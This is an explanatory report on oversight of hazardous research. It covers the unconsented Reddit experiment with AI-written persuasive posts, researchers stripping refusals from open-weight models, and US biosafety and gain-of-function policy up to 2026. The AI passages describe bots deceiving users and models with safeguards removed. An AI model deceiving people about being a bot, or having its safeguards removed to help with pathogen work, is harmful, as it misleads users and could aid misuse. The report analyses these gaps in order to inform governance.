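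The researchers had some reason for secrecy, since people who know they are arguing with a bot may react differently. But that doesn't explain why they didn't ask the moderators, who said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). OpenAI had already studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on its users. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, said that participants must be told about potential risks, even low ones.

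The university formally warned the lead researcher, and Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands, but only after the harm was done. When the moderators asked the university to block publication, it replied that the committee had no power to do so and that blocking it would be out of proportion to the risks, which it called minimal. The researchers then decided not to publish. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. That should help, but researchers could still ignore the committee's advice unless the university makes it binding.

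### Conferences, funders, licenses and hosting platforms

Conferences can influence what researchers publish, but they see the work only after the experiment is over. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks authors whether they have put safeguards in place before releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. Authors answer for themselves and may say the question doesn't apply. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives that answer, explaining that the authors released their code but none of the models they altered. In its guidelines, NeurIPS asks only for a good-faith effort, because effective safeguards are hard to provide.

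A reviewer can still ask authors to remove a dangerous detail, which is useful if they haven't already posted the paper online. But review can come late. ICLR accepted *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study of gpt-oss, for its 2026 conference, months after OpenAI had released the model.

Funders can act earlier because they can withhold money before a project starts. Under a July 2026 policy, the US government already refuses to fund certain experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous and requires further review of others, according to interim guidance from UCLA. A funder could similarly require a security plan before paying for work on altered AI models. That would influence a university laboratory that depends on grants, but a student with a free model and a borrowed computer might not need funding.

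Model licenses give developers little control. OpenAI released gpt-oss with a separate usage policy and under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets people alter and share the software for almost any purpose. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists the same license for Inkling. A stricter license might deter a university whose lawyers read it, but the developer would rarely learn that someone had broken it in private.

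Hosting platforms can remove altered models that people share, though they do not appear to do so consistently. A speaker in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* reported finding some 7,000 models on Hugging Face in 2025 that users had trained to have no safeguards. The Centre for Future Generations counted hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss alone. Removing one now would do little good because so many others are available. Platforms could do more good by focusing on models that have also been trained to be better at a dangerous task, like the biology version of gpt-oss that OpenAI kept private.

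The most practical protection is still for researchers to withhold details, which they can do on their own. They can report that a safeguard failed, and how often, without releasing the altered model or the training data. This makes the work harder for other scientists to check. A trusted evaluator could repeat the most important experiments privately, but no rule requires university researchers to arrange that.

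### Proposals for more review

Most recent proposals for open-weight models apply to developers. *Beyond the Binary* recommends that they provide safety assurances before releasing powerful models. AISI describes audits in which outsiders get full access to a model so they can test what happens when someone alters it. Both would strengthen the kind of review OpenAI arranged for gpt-oss, but neither would determine whether a professor may alter the model after its release.

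University guidance has mostly dealt with uses of AI other than safeguard research. *New Paper Makes the Case for AI-Specific Guidance in Research Oversight* (2026), from Advarra, a company that sells ethics reviews, is about using AI to prepare and review research proposals. In May 2026, a European forum of governments and research organizations updated its guidelines on using generative AI in research. The guidelines aren't binding, but funders and universities give them considerable weight, according to *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards*.

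To review hazardous AI research, a university would need to change what triggers a review. It could ask researchers, even those whose studies have no human participants, whether they plan to weaken a model's safeguards, train it in a dangerous subject or let it act on a network. Institutional biosafety committees already do something similar when they review certain genetic experiments because of what the organisms might do.

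## How do biosafety committees approve risky experiments, and how well has it worked?

A US university biologist who wants to alter a dangerous virus usually needs approval from an institutional biosafety committee, a local group of at least five people who decide whether the laboratory can contain the experiment. This system lets low-risk work go ahead easily and gives closer attention to a small number of hazardous projects. It has done less to prevent accidents after approval. It also depends on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, so a private company that takes no NIH money can ignore it.

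### From a voluntary pause to federal rules

In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, asked colleagues around the world to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources. They worried about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and about putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria, which could then multiply. Nobody had shown that these experiments were dangerous, but the scientists wanted time to find out. As far as anyone knows, their colleagues kept to the pause.

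In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how to end a voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. Scientists would also use weakened organisms that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would be less likely to cause harm. The participants wanted a few experiments to wait for better containment. Critics, including Senator Edward Kennedy, objected that scientists were making public policy in private.

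NIH turned the Asilomar ideas into guidelines in June 1976. These were strict at first, but NIH began relaxing them in 1978 as evidence accumulated that much of the work was safer than people had feared. This example shows that strict early rules for a technology with unclear risks can be relaxed later.

### How a review works

The current rules, last revised in April 2024 (NIH, 2024), sort disease-causing agents into four risk groups. Group 1 agents don't cause disease in healthy adults. Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable. Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease that may be treatable, and Group 4 agents cause serious or lethal disease that usually has no treatment. Laboratories have four biosafety levels, and Level 4 is the most secure.

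An agent's risk group often matches the laboratory's containment level, but it doesn't have to. Scientists can grow dengue virus, a Group 2 agent, in a Level 2 laboratory, but NIH recommends stronger containment for infecting animals with it. NIH acknowledges that assessing risk is "ultimately a subjective process", so it has a committee check the scientist's judgment.

A typical review proceeds as follows:

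1. The scientist makes a first assessment of the risk, proposes a containment level and registers the experiment. The form describes the source and nature of the DNA, the organism that will receive it, and any foreign protein the scientist hopes to produce.
2. The committee confirms which of NIH's categories the experiment belongs to. The category determines who has to approve it.
3. The committee makes its own assessment of the containment needed. It also considers the facilities, the procedures, and the training and experience of the staff.
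4. It approves the plan, asks for changes or refuses. With limited exceptions, it can't accept weaker containment than the guidelines specify unless NIH agrees.
5. The scientist reports problems and submits any later changes to the plan. The committee reviews approved projects periodically.

NIH's categories range from experiments that need a decision by its director to work that nobody has to review:

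| Experiment | Who approves it | When work can start |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a microbe drug resistance it isn't known to acquire naturally, if this could make disease harder to control | NIH's director and the local committee | After approval and at least 15 days of public comment |
| Working with genes for the most potent toxins | NIH's Office of Science Policy and the local committee | After approval |
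| Putting engineered genetic material into research participants | The local committee and any other regulators | After approval |
| Altering agents in Groups 2 to 4, or growing more than 10 liters of an engineered culture | The local committee | After approval |
| Lower-risk work, such as combining genes from harmless bacteria | The local committee | As soon as the scientist registers it |
| Exempt work, such as using synthetic DNA that can't copy itself, alter a genome permanently or produce a potent toxin | Nobody, under these guidelines | Immediately |

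Two of NIH's rules deal with problems that also arose in the AI incidents of July 2026. One requires a biologist who replaces one virus with a more dangerous one to go back to the committee, whereas AISI relied on a decision about internet access that it had made for weaker models. Under the other, if the guidelines don't explicitly cover an experiment, the committee can't authorize it until NIH sets a containment level.

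A biosafety committee decides only whether a laboratory can do an experiment safely and in line with the guidelines. It doesn't have to decide whether the knowledge is worth the risk of creating a new organism, or whether someone could misuse the published result.

### Who sits on the committee

The committee's members must together know enough about genetic engineering to judge the safety of the work and its risks to the public. At least two must have no other connection to the institution and must represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. A local public health official or a doctor would qualify. NIH also recommends including someone from the laboratory's technical staff, who may know better than a professor how people handle the equipment.

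Some institutions also need particular experts. A university with a Level 3 or Level 4 laboratory, for example, must appoint a biological safety officer, who inspects laboratories and investigates accidents. The officer belongs to the committee, so at least one member sees what happens in the laboratory after the committee votes.

Committee members can't take part in reviewing a project they work on or have a direct financial interest in, except to answer the committee's questions. This rule prevents the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the institution still appoints the committee, and three members of a five-person committee can be colleagues of the scientist whose grant is at stake.

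Outside members can also be hard to find. ABSA International (2026), the professional association for biosafety workers, told NIH that the pool of candidates is smaller because of the agency's limits on how far away community members may live and its view of what counts as a conflict of interest.

### Inactive and secretive committees

The Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, tested the system in 2004 by asking several hundred committees for their minutes, which NIH required institutions to release on request. Many committees refused, delayed or sent records with almost no information, and some had apparently never met.

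The group was a critic of the laboratories it surveyed, and poor minutes don't prove that a review was poor, but a committee that never meets can't review anything. The survey suggests that some institutions' committees barely functioned for years, and that NIH, which kept a register of these committees, either hadn't noticed or hadn't acted.

NIH took two decades to make such checks easy. Its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* now requires institutions to post the minutes of every meeting held since June 1, 2025, on a public website. Anyone can now see how often a committee meets, but the minutes may not show how carefully its members read the applications.

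### Texas A&M hides an infection

In February 2006 a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University became infected with *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a long and sometimes severe fever, after helping to clean a chamber used for experiments with airborne germs. *Brucella* was then a select agent, one of the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates separately because of their potential danger. The law required the university to report the infection promptly to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but the university did not report it for more than a year.

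The Sunshine Project found out by requesting the university's records, and made the case public in 2007. It then emerged that three other workers had blood tests showing exposure to the bacterium that causes Q fever, which the university hadn't reported either. CDC suspended all of the university's select-agent research that June, and inspectors found further violations, including missing vials and people working without authorization. In 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million.

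The government imposed serious penalties once it knew what had happened. But it found out only because an outside group filed a records request, which a private laboratory would have had no duty to answer. An approval system needs a way to learn of accidents that doesn't rely entirely on the institution they would embarrass.

### Three accidents at federal laboratories

Federal laboratories also had failures in 2014. In June, CDC staff sent anthrax samples to less secure laboratories, believing the bacteria were dead. Some might have been alive, and dozens of employees had to be treated as possibly exposed, though none fell ill.

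The following month, CDC disclosed that one of its laboratories had accidentally contaminated a mild flu virus with a dangerous bird flu and shipped it to the Department of Agriculture. Scientists there noticed when their chickens died, but about six weeks passed before CDC's leaders heard of it. Also in July, staff clearing out a storage room on NIH's campus found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s, at least two of which contained live virus.

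A review before the experiment could have helped in the anthrax case, because an expert might have asked how the staff knew their method killed every spore. *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* reports that federal panels later recommended that institutions have a body to validate such methods. Finding the smallpox took an inventory, because nobody was using it and no review of new experiments would have found it.

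Neither the anthrax nor the smallpox had been genetically engineered, so NIH's guidelines didn't require a biosafety committee to review work with them. NIH wrote the guidelines around genetic engineering, which worried people in 1974. As a result, they may require more paperwork for a harmless bacterium with an added gene than for an unaltered one that kills people, though a university can ask its committee to review natural pathogens too.

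### Boston University's coronavirus

The Boston case is the clearest test of a committee's own decision, because nothing leaked and the university followed its local procedure. In October 2022, scientists there reported combining the Omicron variant's spike protein with the original strain of the COVID-19 virus to find out whether the spike explained why Omicron caused milder disease. The combined virus killed 80% of the infected mice, compared with none for Omicron and all for the original strain.

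The work took place in a Level 3 laboratory. The university's biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission, a city agency, had both approved it. But officials at the NIH institute that had funded some of the team's work said they first learned of the experiment from the news. They said the grant applications hadn't described it and that they would have wanted to discuss it beforehand. The university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself and had no duty to consult them.

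Defenders pointed out that the combined virus was less deadly to the mice than the original strain, which had already spread around the world. The mice were also unusually vulnerable because scientists had engineered them to be easy to infect. Critics instead compared the virus with Omicron, which spread easily among people, and said the experiment had made that variant much more lethal. Both comparisons are accurate, but which one matters depends on how the combined virus would have spread among people, which the experiment couldn't show.

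The committee was well placed to judge the laboratory, the protective equipment and the staff, but less able to decide for everyone else whether the experiment should happen at all, which falls under separate federal policy on research that could make pathogens more dangerous. If the university was right about its obligations, it could follow every rule without informing the funder. A duty to notify the funder would have closed that gap while leaving the decision with reviewers in Boston.

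### The case for local review

Supporters of local committees argue that a local safety officer can visit a laboratory and see whether its ventilation is unreliable or its new manager is careful, which an official can't do from a distance. NIH relies on this local knowledge even for experiments it reviews itself, by letting the local committee demand stricter precautions.

Graded review also leaves federal officials more time for dangerous experiments. If they had to review every experiment with harmless bacteria, scientists would wait months for approvals that were never in doubt.

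More review doesn't always make research safer. When several institutions work on one study, each institution's committee usually reviews it. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* (Caruso, Myatt and Bierer, 2020) points out that this can add cost and delay without evidence that it improves safety. Committee leaders therefore drafted an agreement that lets one institution's committee review a project for the others.

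In about 50 years, no engineered organism is known to have escaped from a US laboratory working under the guidelines and caused an outbreak among the public. That is reassuring, but it's hard to say how much credit the committees deserve, because much of the work they review was never likely to cause an outbreak and good laboratories would take many of the same precautions anyway.

### Weak authority and missing data

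Some biosafety workers doubt that the committees have enough power. ABSA International drew on surveys of these workers when it asked NIH to give the committees authority and funding comparable to those of the boards that review research on people and animals. In anonymous comments it published, one worker wanted to stop institutions from declaring their own facilities safe after a safety officer has found a gap. Another feared that administrators with no laboratory experience would be "rubber stamping IBC [institutional biosafety committee] approvals".

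These comments come from people who would gain status and money from stronger committees, and they don't show how common the problems are. But the weakness they describe is plausible, because a safety officer who stops a profitable project has to keep working for the people who wanted it.

Biosafety staff from colleges with little research told NIH (2026) that they often struggle to find enough suitable committee members. Even if everyone means well, these committees may be weak because nobody on campus has the right expertise.

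If a university receives NIH money for genetic engineering, all such work there must follow the NIH guidelines, including projects that a company or charity pays for. After a violation, NIH can suspend its funding for this kind of research across the institution or require NIH approval for every such project. These penalties give a large medical school a strong incentive to comply. NIH can only encourage companies without such grants to follow the guidelines.

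Local law sometimes covers private laboratories that the NIH guidelines don't. Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance in 1977 that applied the guidelines to private laboratories as well as to Harvard and MIT. Biotechnology companies have since clustered there, so the approval requirement evidently didn't drive the industry away. But few other American cities have done the same. A similar gap in coverage would be much more serious for AI, because companies that receive no research grants run many of the most hazardous tests.

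Accident data are also thin. Institutions must report significant accidents to NIH within 30 days and certain exposures immediately. For select agents, which fall under separate rules, CDC staff counted 727 reports of possible theft, loss or release between 2004 and 2010, and 11 infections among laboratory workers. Calculating an accident rate would also require knowing how much work the laboratories did and how many accidents went unreported, as happened at Texas A&M.

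Near misses are even harder to count. If a worker's glove tears but a second glove holds, other laboratories could learn from the incident, but the worker's laboratory may have no duty to tell anyone outside. Airlines have learned a great deal from confidential reports of near misses, but US biosafety has had no national system for collecting them.

### What NIH has changed by late 2026

NIH began modernizing biosafety oversight on September 9, 2025 (NIH, 2025). Committees must already post their minutes, but most of the other changes exist only in a draft that NIH published on August 19, 2026. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) invited responses until October 19. The new policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so it can't apply before April 2027.

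The draft would replace the guidelines altogether. A comparison by NIH (2026) includes these changes:

| Subject | Current rule | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | Genetic engineering | Natural human pathogens, toxins and prions as well, but no longer engineered plants |
| Routine projects | The full committee reviews them | One member or a small group can approve specified kinds |
| Weaker containment for Group 3 and 4 agents | NIH approves each project | NIH approves the first request, and local committees can approve later uses |
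| Proof of compliance | The institution registers its committee and updates the membership each year | NIH must approve a written assurance, valid for up to four years |
| Incident reports | Available through freedom-of-information requests | The institution posts them online |

The draft's wider scope closes a gap that could let work with live anthrax escape committee review if nobody had engineered the anthrax. Faster approval for routine work should free some of the time needed to review the new cases. Participants in a meeting with NIH (2026) had favored quicker review for some research but wanted the full committee to keep deciding on Groups 3 and 4, and the draft largely does both. Smaller colleges may still find the wider scope hard to manage.

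Institutions would have to notify NIH of the most serious incidents within 24 hours and send a full report within 30 days. Minor incidents that don't go to NIH would still generally appear on the institution's website if the committee has to review them. A university could still hide an infection, as Texas A&M did, but only by leaving a false public record.

NIH also proposes a national center to collect voluntary, confidential reports of near misses. NIH promises not to use these reports for enforcement or funding decisions unless the incident caused an infection or a release into the environment. Laboratories are more likely to report honestly under this promise than under threat of punishment, but the center will learn little if busy laboratories don't take part.

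The draft extends the conflict-of-interest rule beyond money and personal involvement. It also limits each approval to three years, after which the scientist must register the project again from the beginning. An approval therefore could not stay in force indefinitely while the science changed.

The draft would move some decisions away from NIH. It no longer lists experiments with drug resistance or the most potent toxins among the research that needs federal approval, although other federal policies may still restrict them. Some participants at another meeting had asked NIH to consider giving local safety officers more power in place of NIH approval (NIH, 2026).

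It is unclear whether the draft would have required NIH to approve the Boston experiment. The draft defines a novel agent broadly enough to include a virus combined from several sources. NIH would have to approve work with a novel agent if the government's laboratory-safety manual gave neither a risk group nor a containment level for it. Boston University could have argued that the existing advice on coronaviruses was enough. Even if NIH had disagreed, it would have reviewed how to contain the virus, not whether to make it.

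The policy would still not cover private laboratories without NIH funding. NIH asked the public how to encourage these laboratories to comply voluntarily, but it has not proposed a way to require compliance.

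## What has government policy on dual-use biology research achieved?

US policy on dual-use biology research has changed or stopped a few dangerous experiments, but only four projects went through its strictest review between 2017 and 2024. Dual-use research is meant to do good, but someone could readily use its results to do harm. Nobody knows whether the policy prevented an accident or an attack. In July 2026 the government replaced the old rules with a ban on funding the most dangerous work and announced a single national body to review borderline projects. Like the old rules, the new policy gives the government little control over laboratories that take no federal money.

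### How dual-use review differs from biosafety review

Dual-use reviewers consider what other people could do with a study's results, which a biosafety committee can leave aside. The official definition of "dual use research of concern", as quoted by ASPR, the preparedness agency in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), covers knowledge and products as well as organisms. It applies if someone could directly misuse them to threaten public health, farming, the environment or national security.

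A mousepox experiment published in 2001 shows the difference. Scientists altered the virus in a way that let it defeat vaccines and existing immunity in mice. Mousepox doesn't infect people, so a biosafety committee would have had little reason to object. But smallpox is a related virus. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes in *High Risk Research* (2026) the fear that terrorists could use the same technique to make a vaccine-resistant smallpox strain.

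Dual-use reviewers have to ask scientists to change the experiment, withhold some details or drop the project, because better gloves and ventilation don't reduce the risk of misuse. Universities could nonetheless assign this review to members of their biosafety committees. That saves effort, but an expert in laboratory safety may know little about what an attacker could do with a published method.

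### The bird-flu papers and the first rules

The policy began with a 2004 report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The report called for a review of "experiments of concern", and *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) traces later rules to that call. The government set up a biosecurity advisory board, which helped define the research that needed attention, but the government issued no general rules for eight years.

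In 2011, two research teams announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists often study flu in ferrets because their airways resemble ours. H5N1 occasionally infects people and often kills them, but it doesn't spread easily from person to person. The experiments suggested which mutations might enable it to do so.

By then the experiments were done and the papers were written. The advisory board first urged the journals to leave out the methods, then supported publishing revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that flu researchers voluntarily stopped similar work until January 2013. The board had to judge finished work because nobody had required a dual-use review before the experiments began.

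The government issued its first policy in March 2012, while the dispute continued. Patterson (2012), an NIH official, used the bird-flu case to explain the policy to universities that June. The policy applied to 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins and to seven kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. Federal agencies had to check the projects they funded for any of these experiments on any of the 15 agents.

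A second policy, in September 2014, gave universities a larger role. Scientists had to flag possible dual-use research, a local review body assessed it, and the funding agency approved a plan to reduce the risk. The government argued in the Federal Register (2014) notice that institutions were in the best position to oversee this research because they knew it best. Institutions had a year to comply, according to NIH (2014).

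A Duke University presentation published by COGR, an association of research universities, concluded that scientists were not fully ready to identify dual-use work themselves. Duke was already looking for such work beyond the 15 agents, in all its genetic engineering and high-risk Level 3 research.

A fixed list is easy to use because a scientist can quickly check whether anthrax is on it. But the 2012 list would have missed the mousepox experiment, and it did not include the SARS coronaviruses. The separate list of select agents posed a similar difficulty. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials kept the ordinary virus off that list because adding it would have burdened the laboratories that were testing patients and developing treatments. The law let officials suspend the list's requirements for no more than 60 days.

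### The funding pause and the 2017 framework

In October 2014, after the accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the government stopped funding some gain-of-function research. This research gives an organism a new or stronger trait, and most of it is harmless. The pause covered experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more infectious or more harmful. NIH identified 21 projects that included these experiments.

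HHS replaced the pause in 2017 with a framework for research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. These are pathogens that scientists have made more infectious or more harmful, and that could probably spread widely among people and cause serious disease. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) describes how the review worked:

1. NIH or another HHS agency decided that a proposal was scientifically sound and that it might fund the work.
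2. The agency judged whether the project was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" such a pathogen. If so, it referred the project to a review group in HHS.
3. The group weighed risks and benefits, checked the laboratory's ability to work safely, and asked whether a safer method could answer the same question.
4. It sent the agency a recommendation, which the agency did not have to follow.

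The group reviewed four projects before the framework ended. ASPR's *Research Reviews* records the results:

| Year of referral | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | How H7N9 bird flu could become able to spread through the air | NIH funded it with changes |
| 2018 | How bird flu viruses spread among mammals | NIH funded it with changes |
| 2019 | A network of influenza research centers | NIH funded only the parts without enhanced pathogens |
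| 2024 | Not published | NIH funded none of it |

The review therefore made a difference each time it took place. *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) says the group let almost all the projects proceed unmodified, but ASPR's record contradicts this. GAO and ASPR have a smaller disagreement about the 2019 project. GAO reported that the group had found it acceptable with extra precautions, while ASPR says the group rejected the part with enhanced pathogens. They agree that NIH did not fund that part.

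Scientists sometimes waited years for a decision. NIH funded the two bird-flu projects in 2013, but the 2014 pause halted the experiments in question. NIH did not release money for them until 2019, more than four years after the pause began, although the teams could spend their funds on other research in the meantime.

### Projects the reviewers never saw

Four projects in about seven years is a small number, but it doesn't prove that officials missed many others, because few scientists try to make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous. By comparison, NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involved agents on the older dual-use list.

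The weakness was that the HHS group could review only what a funding agency sent it. GAO found no agreed meaning for the phrase "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people might take it to mean more likely than not, and others to mean certain. NIH officials thought the wording was clear enough, but NIH's infectious-disease institute wrote extra guidance telling staff to refer doubtful cases.

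NIH awarded a disputed grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that studied bat coronaviruses with partners including a laboratory in Wuhan, China, but never referred the grant for further review. NIH officials told GAO this was because nobody had shown that these bat viruses infected people, and because NIH did not expect the experiments to make them more harmful or infectious in humans. When EcoHealth reported that it had combined parts of different viruses, NIH added a condition requiring EcoHealth to stop if the new viruses grew much better than the originals.

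The viruses in those studies were only distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19, so the grant is not evidence that this research caused the pandemic. But NIH's extra condition shows that its staff saw some chance of an unwelcome result. An outside group could have helped decide how much risk was acceptable, but it never saw the grant, because the agency that wanted to fund the work also decided whether it needed review. The group also did not review Boston University's coronavirus experiment, which NIH officials learned about from the news.

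Outsiders had trouble checking the review group's work. HHS did not publish the group's membership, and officials said staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. That is a good reason to withhold names, but HHS could have described the members' expertise and explained how they applied their criteria. GAO recommended in January 2023 that HHS do this and set a clear standard for referrals. HHS had done neither by December 2025.

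### A merged policy that never took effect

In May 2024 the White House combined the older dual-use rules and the 2017 framework into one policy with two categories, one for dual-use research of concern and the other for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The policy covered more experiments than the earlier rules had, but fewer than an earlier proposal that many scientists had opposed, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

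Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for tighter control, gave the policy an A minus. He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would still not get detailed information about risky projects.

People who had to carry out the policy found it unclear. In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues held a two-day workshop in Nevada with 45 biosafety officers, researchers and others, many of whom would have had to explain the rules to scientists. The participants supported the policy's goals but said that it left important terms undefined and gave universities more work without more money. One said that some staff "literally don't know how to apply this". The participants were invited volunteers, so their views may not be typical.

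On May 5, 2025, one day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it by early September. He also ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. The White House missed the September deadline by more than ten months.

The suspension pleased almost nobody. NIH suspended 40 projects in July 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, as 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports. Tuberculosis is serious, but it spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Britschgi found almost no virus research on the list. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a prominent critic of gain-of-function work, accused NIH staff of protecting virology projects by not reporting them. NIH rejected separate claims that it planned to continue funding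 dangerous work, and said it strongly supported the order.

Whatever the reason for the selection, the broad definition did not lead NIH to the projects that most worried the order's supporters, and it interrupted research that seems to have posed little risk of a pandemic.

### What the July 2026 policy forbids

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated July 20, and the White House released it on July 28. It bans federal funding for research that aims at, achieves or runs a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, if the work could also do serious harm to society:

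- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- helping it survive, spread or disperse
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or restoring an extinct or eradicated agent

These outcomes are almost the same as the seven kinds of experiment in the 2012 policy. The main changes are that the new policy drops the list of 15 agents and forbids funding where the old one required a review. The first outcome includes creating mirror organisms, which scientists would build from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Nobody has made one, but some scientists fear that such an organism could threaten all living things.

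The policy treats research as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function work if it could lead to one of the outcomes and do serious harm. Experts must see more than a trivial chance of the outcome. An agency may fund such work if a review confirms that the ban doesn't cover it.

A typical proposal would go through these steps:

1. The lead scientist decides whether the project falls under either definition and attests to the answer in writing. An official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate.
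2. If the project might be covered, the scientist and a local review body make a first assessment of its risks and benefits. The body needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest.
3. The funding agency checks the scientist's answer. If it is considering the project for funding, it asks for a full assessment and a plan to prevent the dangerous outcome.
4. A single national review body, independent of the funding agencies, makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days. It must be able to review urgent cases within 30.
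5. If the agency funds the project, the local body checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan.

If the work unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Grants will also state that compliance matters to the government's decision to pay, so an institution that lies about compliance could face a fraud claim.

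The national body may audit up to 25% of scientists' attestations that their work isn't covered. This addresses the main weakness of the 2017 framework by letting someone other than the scientist and the funder look for missed projects. But the policy sets no minimum, so the body could audit very few. The body also gives only a recommendation, as the HHS group did.

The policy is inconsistent about how long agencies have to issue guidance, giving 180 days in one place and 120 in another. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the expected start, but 180 days would run until January 2027. Universities have 180 days to create their local bodies. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that suspended research stays suspended until the agency sets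 its own requirements. If NIH took the full 180 days, some projects would have been suspended for about a year and a half.

The national body was due within 90 days. ASPR said that a federally funded research center would run it, to keep it independent, and that details would follow.

### Computer work is mostly exempt

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including writing biological software and using it to design new forms of biological agents, unless the research involves a foreign institution, person or country that the government considers a security concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous agent that resulted from such research.

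A university team could therefore remove the refusals from an open-weight model and train it on virology without needing this review. The policy's definition of serious consequences mentions that information can cause harm, but the ban covers only research "with a biological agent", and a computer model isn't one.

Officials had known about this gap for years. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the government's biosecurity advisers were already discussing programs that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster. The 2026 policy leaves the subject to a White House group that will monitor developments in AI and biology. The month before, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a letter asking Congress to require checks on orders of synthetic DNA (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*). Like the new policy, these checks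 would apply at about the point when someone tries to turn a design into a physical organism.

There is a reasonable case for the exemption, because biologists use computer models constantly, most of this work is harmless, and reviewing every project would overwhelm the national body. But this case rests on the assumption that the danger starts in the laboratory. If a published model lets many more people design a pathogen, a later check on one university's grant application will not stop the others from doing so.

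### Too much control or too little?

Critics who want stronger control object most to letting funding agencies police themselves. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who briefly advised NIH on the new policy, told Britschgi that officials had argued over how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process for national security reasons. The final version allows a faster review on those grounds, but not an exemption. Bills introduced in Congress in March 2025 would create an independent board to approve funding for high-risk research. A board created by law would also be harder for the next president to abolish.

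Critics who want less control fear that broad wording will scare scientists away from useful work. The American Society for Microbiology said that the 2026 policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research.

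Lipsitch, who favors strict rules, shares some of the concern about the policy's wording. He said its effects could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. One reason is a footnote that tells reviewers to weigh a project's possible contribution to medicines and vaccines against its possible harm. Two careful reviewers could weigh these differently and disagree about whether the same experiment is banned.

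GAO's review of the evidence gives little support to either side. Seven of the eight experts it interviewed said that this research had advanced knowledge of pathogens. The experts split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines or treatments for specific viruses. Seven could not name an outbreak that it had definitely caused, while the eighth blamed it for COVID-19 "beyond a reasonable doubt". With so little agreement about the research's harms and benefits, nobody can calculate whether the rules have done more good than harm.

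The case for some review before funding is still strong, because a single mistake could affect millions of people and the four HHS reviews show that experts can find safer versions of a project. The case for a broad ban is weaker, because the suspensions of 2025 suggest that the government can't yet reliably separate the few dangerous projects from the many harmless ones.

### Private laboratories

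Every version of the policy has depended on federal money. A university that takes such money must now check all its life-science research, including work that a company or charity pays for, and report any covered projects to its main funding agency each year. An institution without federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to do something similar. Under the policy, failing to do so may affect its chances of getting future federal grants and contracts.

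The government doesn't know how much research this leaves out. White House officials could not tell GAO how much research on enhanced pandemic pathogens was privately funded. They had designed the 2017 rules on the understanding that the federal government funded most of it. Private laboratories must register if they hold select agents, but a laboratory could alter a virus that isn't a select agent without any federal agency knowing.

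The policy acknowledges that stopping all dangerous research would take a new law, and it assigns a group of officials to explore the options. Participants in the 2024 workshop worried that risky work would meanwhile move to places with fewer rules. There is little evidence on whether this has happened, partly because nobody is required to record such moves.

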